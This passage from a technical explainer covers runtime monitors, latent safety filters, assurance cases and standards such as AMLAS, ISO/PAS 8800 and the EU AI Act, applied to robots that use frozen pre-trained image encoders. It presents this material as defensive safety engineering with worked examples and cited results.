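Here x contains two angles and their speeds, and the matrix P sets the shape of the region. The backup took over when this value reached 1, and the network regained control only when the value fell below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevented rapid switching. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, it drifted towards falling under the network's control, the monitor switched to the backup, and the backup recovered it.

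The second system was a four-wheeled rover, much like the delivery robot, in a laboratory corridor. Its neural network steered using three distances measured by a laser scanner, and the camera was used only to detect a printed code at the end of the course. The monitor and the backup used only the laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a human operator allowed it to continue.

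Nesti and colleagues checked that the zones were large enough by driving the rover toward a wall at about 3 m/s. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within the scanner's 100 ms cycle. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still finished the course because the backup slowed it near the walls.

These are demonstrations on individual runs, with no measured collision rate and no large image encoder. The backup also has blind spots. It ignored everything above the rover's height of 0.5 m, and the researchers limited the size of the side zones because larger ones would have caused too many stops in a corridor 2 m wide. The design still addresses the dark-coat problem well, since a laser scanner does not depend on how the encoder represents a coat.

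### Switching in time

A correct alarm does not help if it comes too late for the backup controller to prevent a collision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers specify a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor. It also warns that monitors themselves can fail, for instance because their data is old, a threshold is wrong, or they raise so many alerts that people stop responding.

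The monitor has to predict the worst state that the learned controller's next command could produce, and switch to the backup before that command takes effect if the backup could not recover from that state. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s toward a person 0.6 m away. The backup could still stop it in 0.5 m, so a monitor that checks only the current state would not switch. If the learned controller then accelerates at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the robot reaches 1.1 m/s and needs 0.605 m to stop, but only 0.495 m is left.

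Nesti and colleagues explain that a stability guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out of the pendulum system because computing time was limited, the calculated region was smaller than the true one, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. These are sensible engineering reasons, but without the prediction, the system's stability is well tested rather than proven.

Some monitors are too slow. *ReAP* (2026) compared methods for predicting failures of a robot model in three real manipulation tasks and reported running times from about 10 to 776 milliseconds. The delivery robot would travel 1.55 m during the longest. *ReAP*'s own method had balanced accuracies of 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone, so 80% could mean missing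 one failure in five and interrupting one success in five.

The backup also needs a safe action to take. Stopping works for a slow robot in a wide corridor, but an upright pendulum falls if its motor stops, and a walking robot may fall too. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. Even the delivery robot should not stop in a fire doorway, so its backup might have to creep forward to a clear space, which requires trustworthy information about what lies ahead. If the monitor stops the robot whenever an image looks strange, someone could also easily use a poster to make it block the corridor.

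### Safety filters that use encoder features

The region from which the pendulum's backup controller can recover has a fairly simple formula. For a robot that receives only images, researchers can train a network to estimate this region from the encoder's features, which gives a latent safety filter.

Let h(s) be a number that is negative when state s is a failure, such as a collision, and positive otherwise. The value V(s) is the lowest h that the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

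V(s) = min{ h(s), max_a V(F(s, a)) }

F(s, a) is the state that follows action a. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For the delivery robot heading towards a stationary person, h could be the distance d, and V would be d − v²/(2b), the distance left after braking. At 2 m/s and 1 m from the person, h is 1 but V is −1.

The filter's network Q(z, a) estimates this value for each possible action a from the features z. If the normal controller's action scores below a chosen margin, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

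Tabbara and colleagues compared filters built on five kinds of encoder output. Two were DINOv2's summary list and its full set of patch features. The others came from VC-1 and R3M, which their developers had trained for robotics, and from a ResNet-50 classifier. In one simulated task, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. In another, a car seen from above had to pass two obstacles. In the third, CarGoal, a car with the camera mounted on it had to reach a goal among hazards. The researchers used a fourth environment, a driving simulator, only to test whether networks could recognise failures.

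The table shows the average number of time steps the system spent in a failure state per attempt, over 50 attempts, first with the encoder frozen and then after fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Apple in bowl | Two obstacles | CarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, summary | 1.28 → 0.42 | 4.96 → 0.60 | 48.62 → 30.68 |
| DINOv2, patches | 3.52 → 4.62 | 9.80 → 2.58 | 57.70 → 35.78 |
| VC-1 | 4.76 → 1.74 | 8.92 → 7.26 | 53.48 → 19.40 |
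| R3M | 1.88 → 0.44 | 8.44 → 7.90 | 73.42 → 48.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.40 → 5.30 | 8.76 → 5.50 | 54.82 → 19.74 |
| Trained from scratch | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.04 |
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 |

Fine-tuning reduced failures in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the two-obstacle task, four of the five frozen encoders gave worse results than using no filter. Adding a filter does not necessarily make a robot safer, because a filter that wrongly classifies states as recoverable or unrecoverable can replace a good action with a bad one.

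Fewer failures often came with lower task success. In CarGoal, the car always reached its goal without a filter, but only 20% to 32% of the time with the fine-tuned encoders. VC-1 had the fewest failures there and reached the goal in 24% of attempts. A car that rarely gets far has fewer chances to hit something, so a builder should always check both the failure rate and the success rate.

A builder who wants to keep the encoder frozen can apply the filter to the next features predicted by a learned world model. In the apple task, this reduced failures from 3.52 to 1.86 with DINOv2's patch features but raised them from 1.88 to 8.14 with R3M. DINOv2's patch features were among the best for recognising failures in three of the environments, but they never gave the safest filter. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the value is harder to learn from these features because they contain roughly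 75,000 numbers per picture.

In all three tasks, the supervised controller did not use the filter's encoder. In the apple task, for example, it had direct access to the positions of the apple and the bowl. The results therefore do not show how well a filter works when it shares a blind spot with the controller. Such a blind spot could make a filter less effective if it used the delivery robot's own frozen encoder.

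## Assurance cases, standards and regulation

The delivery robot's builder may by now have a hash for the encoder, test results for the guard, a braking calculation and a backup laser scanner. None of these alone shows that the robot is safe enough to drive among people. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about the whole system. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

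### From evidence to an argument

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how a goal splits into smaller goals, and a solution is the evidence for a goal that needs no further splitting. The diagram also records the context and assumptions under which each claim holds.

For the delivery robot, the top goal might be that the robot does not hit people in this building. One smaller goal is that it stops within 2 metres when braking from full speed. The solution is a braking test, with the assumption that the floor is dry. If the floor is wet, the test result is still correct but no longer supports the goal.

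An argument set out in a long, tidy diagram can look much stronger than it is, because every claim it depends on adds another way for it to fail. If the argument needs ten claims and the builder is 95% sure of each, the probability that all ten are true is about 60% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not.

### The AMLAS stages for the "person present" head

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained component. The method has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brakes, which is close to what the robot's guard does.

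The first stage, scoping, starts from the hazards of the whole system. In Paterson and colleagues' example, a camera-based stop-sign detector must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The delivery robot's builder could require the guard to report a stationary person before the robot comes within 2.2 metres of them, in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters.

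The wording of such requirements matters because a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass if engineers apply the 95% to all frames together. At ten frames per second, false detections in 1% of frames amount to one every ten seconds, so the rest of the car has to filter them out.

The first gap here is that a downloaded encoder comes with no safety requirements. Its developers wanted features that, for example, match captions or stay similar across crops of the same picture. They did not know that a robot's braking would depend on those features. The builder can write a requirement for the guard, but cannot trace it back to any goal the encoder's developers had.

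The second stage translates the requirements into measurable properties of the trained model. Paterson and colleagues ask for at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness. For the stop signs, they set a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and errors in position. The detector must stay at or above this minimum in rain, fog, glare and different levels of light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

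A combined score can improve even when misses rise, if position accuracy improves enough, so Paterson and colleagues require a justification that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. The delivery robot's builder can avoid the problem by setting separate limits for missed people and false alarms. Requirements for the encoder are harder to write. A useful one would be that its features differ clearly between an empty corridor and the same corridor with a person in dark clothes, and the builder would have to test whether they do.

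In the third stage, developers show that their data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, gives more detail on the same stop-sign example. The data are about 52,000 pictures of 43 classes of sign on German roads. Completeness is demanding even for this modest detector, because the six listed conditions have 1,728 combinations, and covering each one for every class would take at least 74,304 pictures. However, some combinations cannot occur in practice, and the example adds synthetic pictures where heavy rain is too rare.

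The builder can make this argument for the corridor pictures used to train the guard's head, but usually not for the encoder's training images. Without a list of those images, the builder cannot check how many show a person in a wheelchair or a dim corridor, or who wrote the captions.

The fourth stage covers training. Developers log their decisions and the reasons for them, which is easy for a small head, but for the encoder they have only what its publisher released. Paterson and colleagues allow developers to start from another system's network, in their example one from an autonomous truck. They argue that the driving scenes are similar enough for the old weights to be a good starting point. That explains why training will be faster, but it is weak evidence that the new system won't inherit faults from the truck's network. The argument is weaker still for an encoder trained on web pictures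 and used in an office corridor.

Verification, the fifth stage, is where a builder can do the most without the publisher's help. People who did not develop the model test it on separate data, including extra pictures of difficult conditions. Hawkins reports that the chosen stop-sign model kept its required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. This result helps only if someone shows that real fog stays below that level. For the guard, extra difficult pictures do not replace the roughly 30,000 independent encounters that the zero-failure rule requires.

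Good tests can partly make up for unknown training data, but not for the lack of access to the developer. If tests show that the guard misses people on crutches, the builder cannot ask which training pictures caused the fault or order a corrected encoder. The builder can then only retrain the head, fine-tune the encoder, replace it, or keep the robot away from places where the fault matters.

The sixth stage, deployment, checks that the model still works on the robot's own computer and camera, and that someone will notice when the assumptions stop being true. Paterson and colleagues describe a case of this in a system already in clinical use for diagnosing prostate cancer, which could classify a sample correctly and still mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so the developers had to return to the first stage's hazard analysis.

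The publisher of an encoder offered as a free download may not know which robots contain it, and so cannot warn their builders about a fault. The builders have to watch for fault reports themselves.

### What another system can reuse

Several robots may use the same frozen encoder, and their builders can avoid repeating work by sharing the safety evidence that describes the encoder alone. The rest of the evidence depends on the head attached to the encoder, the camera, the brakes or the building where the robot operates.

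| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can another system reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder is the file that the publisher released | hash and signature | Yes, but each robot must check its own copy |
| The encoder's training data suit the task | description of the data and how the publisher selected them | The description yes, if it exists; the judgement of suitability no |
| The encoder contains no planted trigger | searches for backdoors, trust in the publisher | Yes for the same file, but the evidence is weak |
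| The features separate people from empty corridors | paired pictures and test heads | Only with the same image preparation and similar cameras and scenes |
| The guard's requirement makes the robot safe enough | hazard analysis and braking calculation | No |
| The head's training pictures are suitable | data log and checks of the labels | Only where the camera and surroundings match |
| The guard misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 | independent encounters in the operational domain | No, produce it again |
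| The compressed model works on the robot's computer | tests on that computer | Only for the same model, hardware and software |
| The robot stays safe when the guard misses someone | tests of the fallback controller, the scanner and the brakes | No, produce it again |
| Somebody will notice when an assumption fails | monitors and incident reports | The design yes, the alarm limits no |

The evidence that transfers most easily between systems is mostly about the file's identity and general properties, but the encounter test, which takes the most work, has to be done on each system. Sharing evidence is still worthwhile because, if a popular encoder has a known blind spot, every builder can test for it first. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry of checked safety cases that oversight bodies could use to compare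 systems and trace changes. A similar registry for encoders would save builders a lot of repeated work.

### What reopens the case

Lee and colleagues warn that another firm's language model may change without notice, so companies that depend on it may no longer be using the version they tested. A frozen encoder stored on the robot avoids this problem because its weights change only when the builder installs new ones, but much else can change around it.

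In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues proposed building monitors directly from the assumptions in the safety case. When a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, people assess which parts of the argument the failure affects. They may then introduce a new model or restrict where the system operates.

A guard that misses 1 person in 200 in unlit corridors and nobody elsewhere meets the target of 1 miss in 10,000 only while no more than 2% of encounters happen in the dark. If several lamps fail and the share rises to 10%, the miss rate becomes 1 in 2,000, although nothing in the robot has changed. A light sensor could count the dark encounters and alert the builder before the share reaches 2%. The robot could avoid those corridors until someone replaces the lamps.

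A new encoder version requires rechecking almost all the evidence in the assurance case. Heads trained on the old encoder's features may not work with the new ones, and earlier searches for blind spots and backdoors covered only the old encoder. The hazard analysis and braking tests remain valid if the robot's speed and brakes are unchanged.

Compressing a model changes its weights, even though its design stays the same. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's software stores the weights at lower precision than the development software, so they repeat the verification on the car's hardware. The delivery robot's builder could run both the original and compressed versions of the guard on the recordings from the encounter test. If the original missed nobody in 30,000 encounters and the compressed version misses three people, the recordings support only the claim that the compressed version's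 miss rate is below about 1 in 3,900, so it fails.

A new camera can change the features even if the resolution stays the same. Hawkins says that training pictures should reflect the type of camera and its position on the vehicle. Yet in the example, pictures from a different camera are acceptable because that camera has comparable performance and identical resolution. The example gives no mounting position for it. For a robot with a camera near the floor, the mounting height determines whether a picture shows a person's face or only their shoes.

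A new operational domain needs new evidence about the surroundings and what people do in them. In the stop-sign example, developers adapt German data for British roads by removing pictures of signs that Britain does not use. The data then meet the rule that every sign must be British, but they still lack the British signs that Germany does not use, which developers would have to photograph or generate separately.

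Retraining only the head is the change that takes the least work. Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need new assurance work for the frozen part of a model, but they had no strategy yet for assuring a model in parts. Some earlier work can clearly be reused. The encoder's hash, inventory entry and stored features all remain valid, so the builder can run a new head on 30,000 recorded encounters within minutes. The miss rate depends on both the encoder and the head, so the builder still needs to recalculate it. If the builder keeps choosing heads by their results on the same recordings, the recordings stop being an independent test.

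Failures in service can reveal conditions missing from the test list. In 2026 the robotaxi companies Zoox and Waymo had recalls, Zoox's related to smoke and Waymo's to construction zones. The six conditions in the stop-sign example include fog but neither smoke nor construction zones, so a detector could pass every test in that example without being tested in either. The public reports do not establish whether a frozen pre-trained module was at fault in either case. A planner can also respond badly to a scene that perception described correctly, which would require quite a different repair.

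### Safety cases for systems that act

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, so it fits the guard but not the robot's delivery policy. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to policies that learn from a reward. Its example is a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle that must have at least a 60% probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and limit the risk of hitting an obstacle.

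A policy creates much of its own data by acting, so Imrie and colleagues replace the fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and have an independent team write the verification plan. They also advise developers to assume that they can learn little about the agent's overall behaviour from the reward. This is sound advice for the delivery robot, because its "parcel delivered" head can give a perfect score when no parcels arrive.

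The simulated vehicle has range sensors that report its goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle directly, so the example leaves out camera encoder errors. A builder who combines the two methods also needs to support the claim that the guard's miss rate holds for the images the camera captures under the trained policy. The builder needs to recheck that claim after retraining the policy, even if the guard hasn't changed.

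*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable argument patterns for driving systems that take spoken or written instructions. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both matter because a car that refused every instruction would reject all the dangerous ones but be useless.

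Yu and colleagues built the patterns from a standard hazard analysis, which they extended to include safe events. They considered nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. An instruction to reverse, for example, may be safe on an empty road but dangerous with a pedestrian behind the car. They then applied the patterns to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives using a camera in the CARLA simulator.

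The pattern for rejecting instructions depends on a claim about perception. If the image encoder gives no usable sign of the pedestrian, the language model has no basis for rejecting the instruction to reverse. SimLingo's safety case includes a goal that the system processes camera information properly, but the two new patterns concern instructions and do not show how to support that goal. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies in perception, ambiguous or hostile language, and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

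The procedure is to search the system's documentation for evidence supporting each of the lowest-level goals. This could be difficult for a model with a downloaded encoder, since the required document may not exist. The case study is a useful outline of the claims needed for such a car, but it is not evidence that a vision-language-action model is safe on a public road.

### Standards for road vehicles

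Road vehicles have more detailed standards than delivery robots, and a robot builder can borrow from them. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, according to the catalogue of ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

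According to Hawkins, developers working under it must trace each safety requirement for the AI system to a vehicle requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of failure. They must describe the allowed inputs both as road conditions and as data properties, such as image size and resolution. If the AI system meets a requirement for only some of these inputs, they must report the limits to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then add other protection. In BSI's example, a program that checks images before they reach the detector can reject one that is too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state.

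Developers also must justify their choice of AI technology, analyse the data for gaps that could cause harm, and assess differences between the development computer and the one in the car. They test AI components separately where possible and again after integration, with a pass or fail criterion for every test.

A frozen downloaded encoder fits some of these duties well because it is easy to test separately and its file stays the same between the separate test and the integrated one. Two other duties are harder to meet. Developers must train AI models on a dataset that has gone through the required safety analysis, but the encoder's publisher finished training it long before the car project began. Developers must also provide evidence to support confidence that the system has no unintended functions, and it is hard even to list the functions of an encoder that can represent almost anything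 in a photograph.

The ISS catalogue lists the specification as due for revision. ISS also records that a proposal for a second part ended on 16 March 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the August 2023 draft of ISO/PAS 8926, covers software that existed before the car project, such as operating systems and device drivers. This software was not built to order or developed under ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars. A company using such software has to show that the software meets the requirements of its new role, that unused functions do not interfere with safety, and that unintended behaviour is absent or poses a low enough risk.

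The amount of work depends on uncertainty about how the software's developers worked, which makes hidden faults more likely, and on the software's complexity, which makes such faults harder to find. A company can also set a complexity limit above which it should not use the software.

An encoder from an outside publisher will usually score badly on uncertainty. Complexity is harder to score, because the draft's numerical examples are lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. The program that runs a vision transformer is short and has few branches, so a line count would make the encoder look like one of the safest parts of the car. DINOv3 versions with 21 million and 7 billion weights could run on nearly the same code and get nearly the same score, although almost everything they do depends on the weights. The draft also allows qualitative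 measures, and a builder would need one that accounts for the weights and the range of possible pictures.

### Aviation and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) that a company that wants to reuse a trained model should compare the model's old and new purposes, operational domains and performance requirements, and check that adequate technical documentation exists. For an off-the-shelf model, the company should also analyse the functions it does not need and prepare to deactivate them.

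That last step makes sense for a program with separate functions. In an encoder, the builder cannot turn off the ability to represent cats without affecting how it represents people, because the same weights contribute to both. The builder can restrict what the heads use, but the unused information remains in the features. EASA has since moved towards formal rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal on trustworthy AI, and published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026.

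The EU AI Act places the main duties for a high-risk system on its provider, usually the company that sells it under its own name. Article 25 requires the provider and the suppliers of its AI components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A robot builder who buys an encoder could use such an agreement to obtain a description of the training data, test results and warnings about faults found later.

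The duty does not apply to suppliers who make a component public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This exemption protects researchers who publish their work, but it also covers many of the encoders builders are most likely to download. If the robot counts as high-risk, the builder must still meet the provider's duties, with only the publisher's papers and the builder's own tests as evidence. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws.

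The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.
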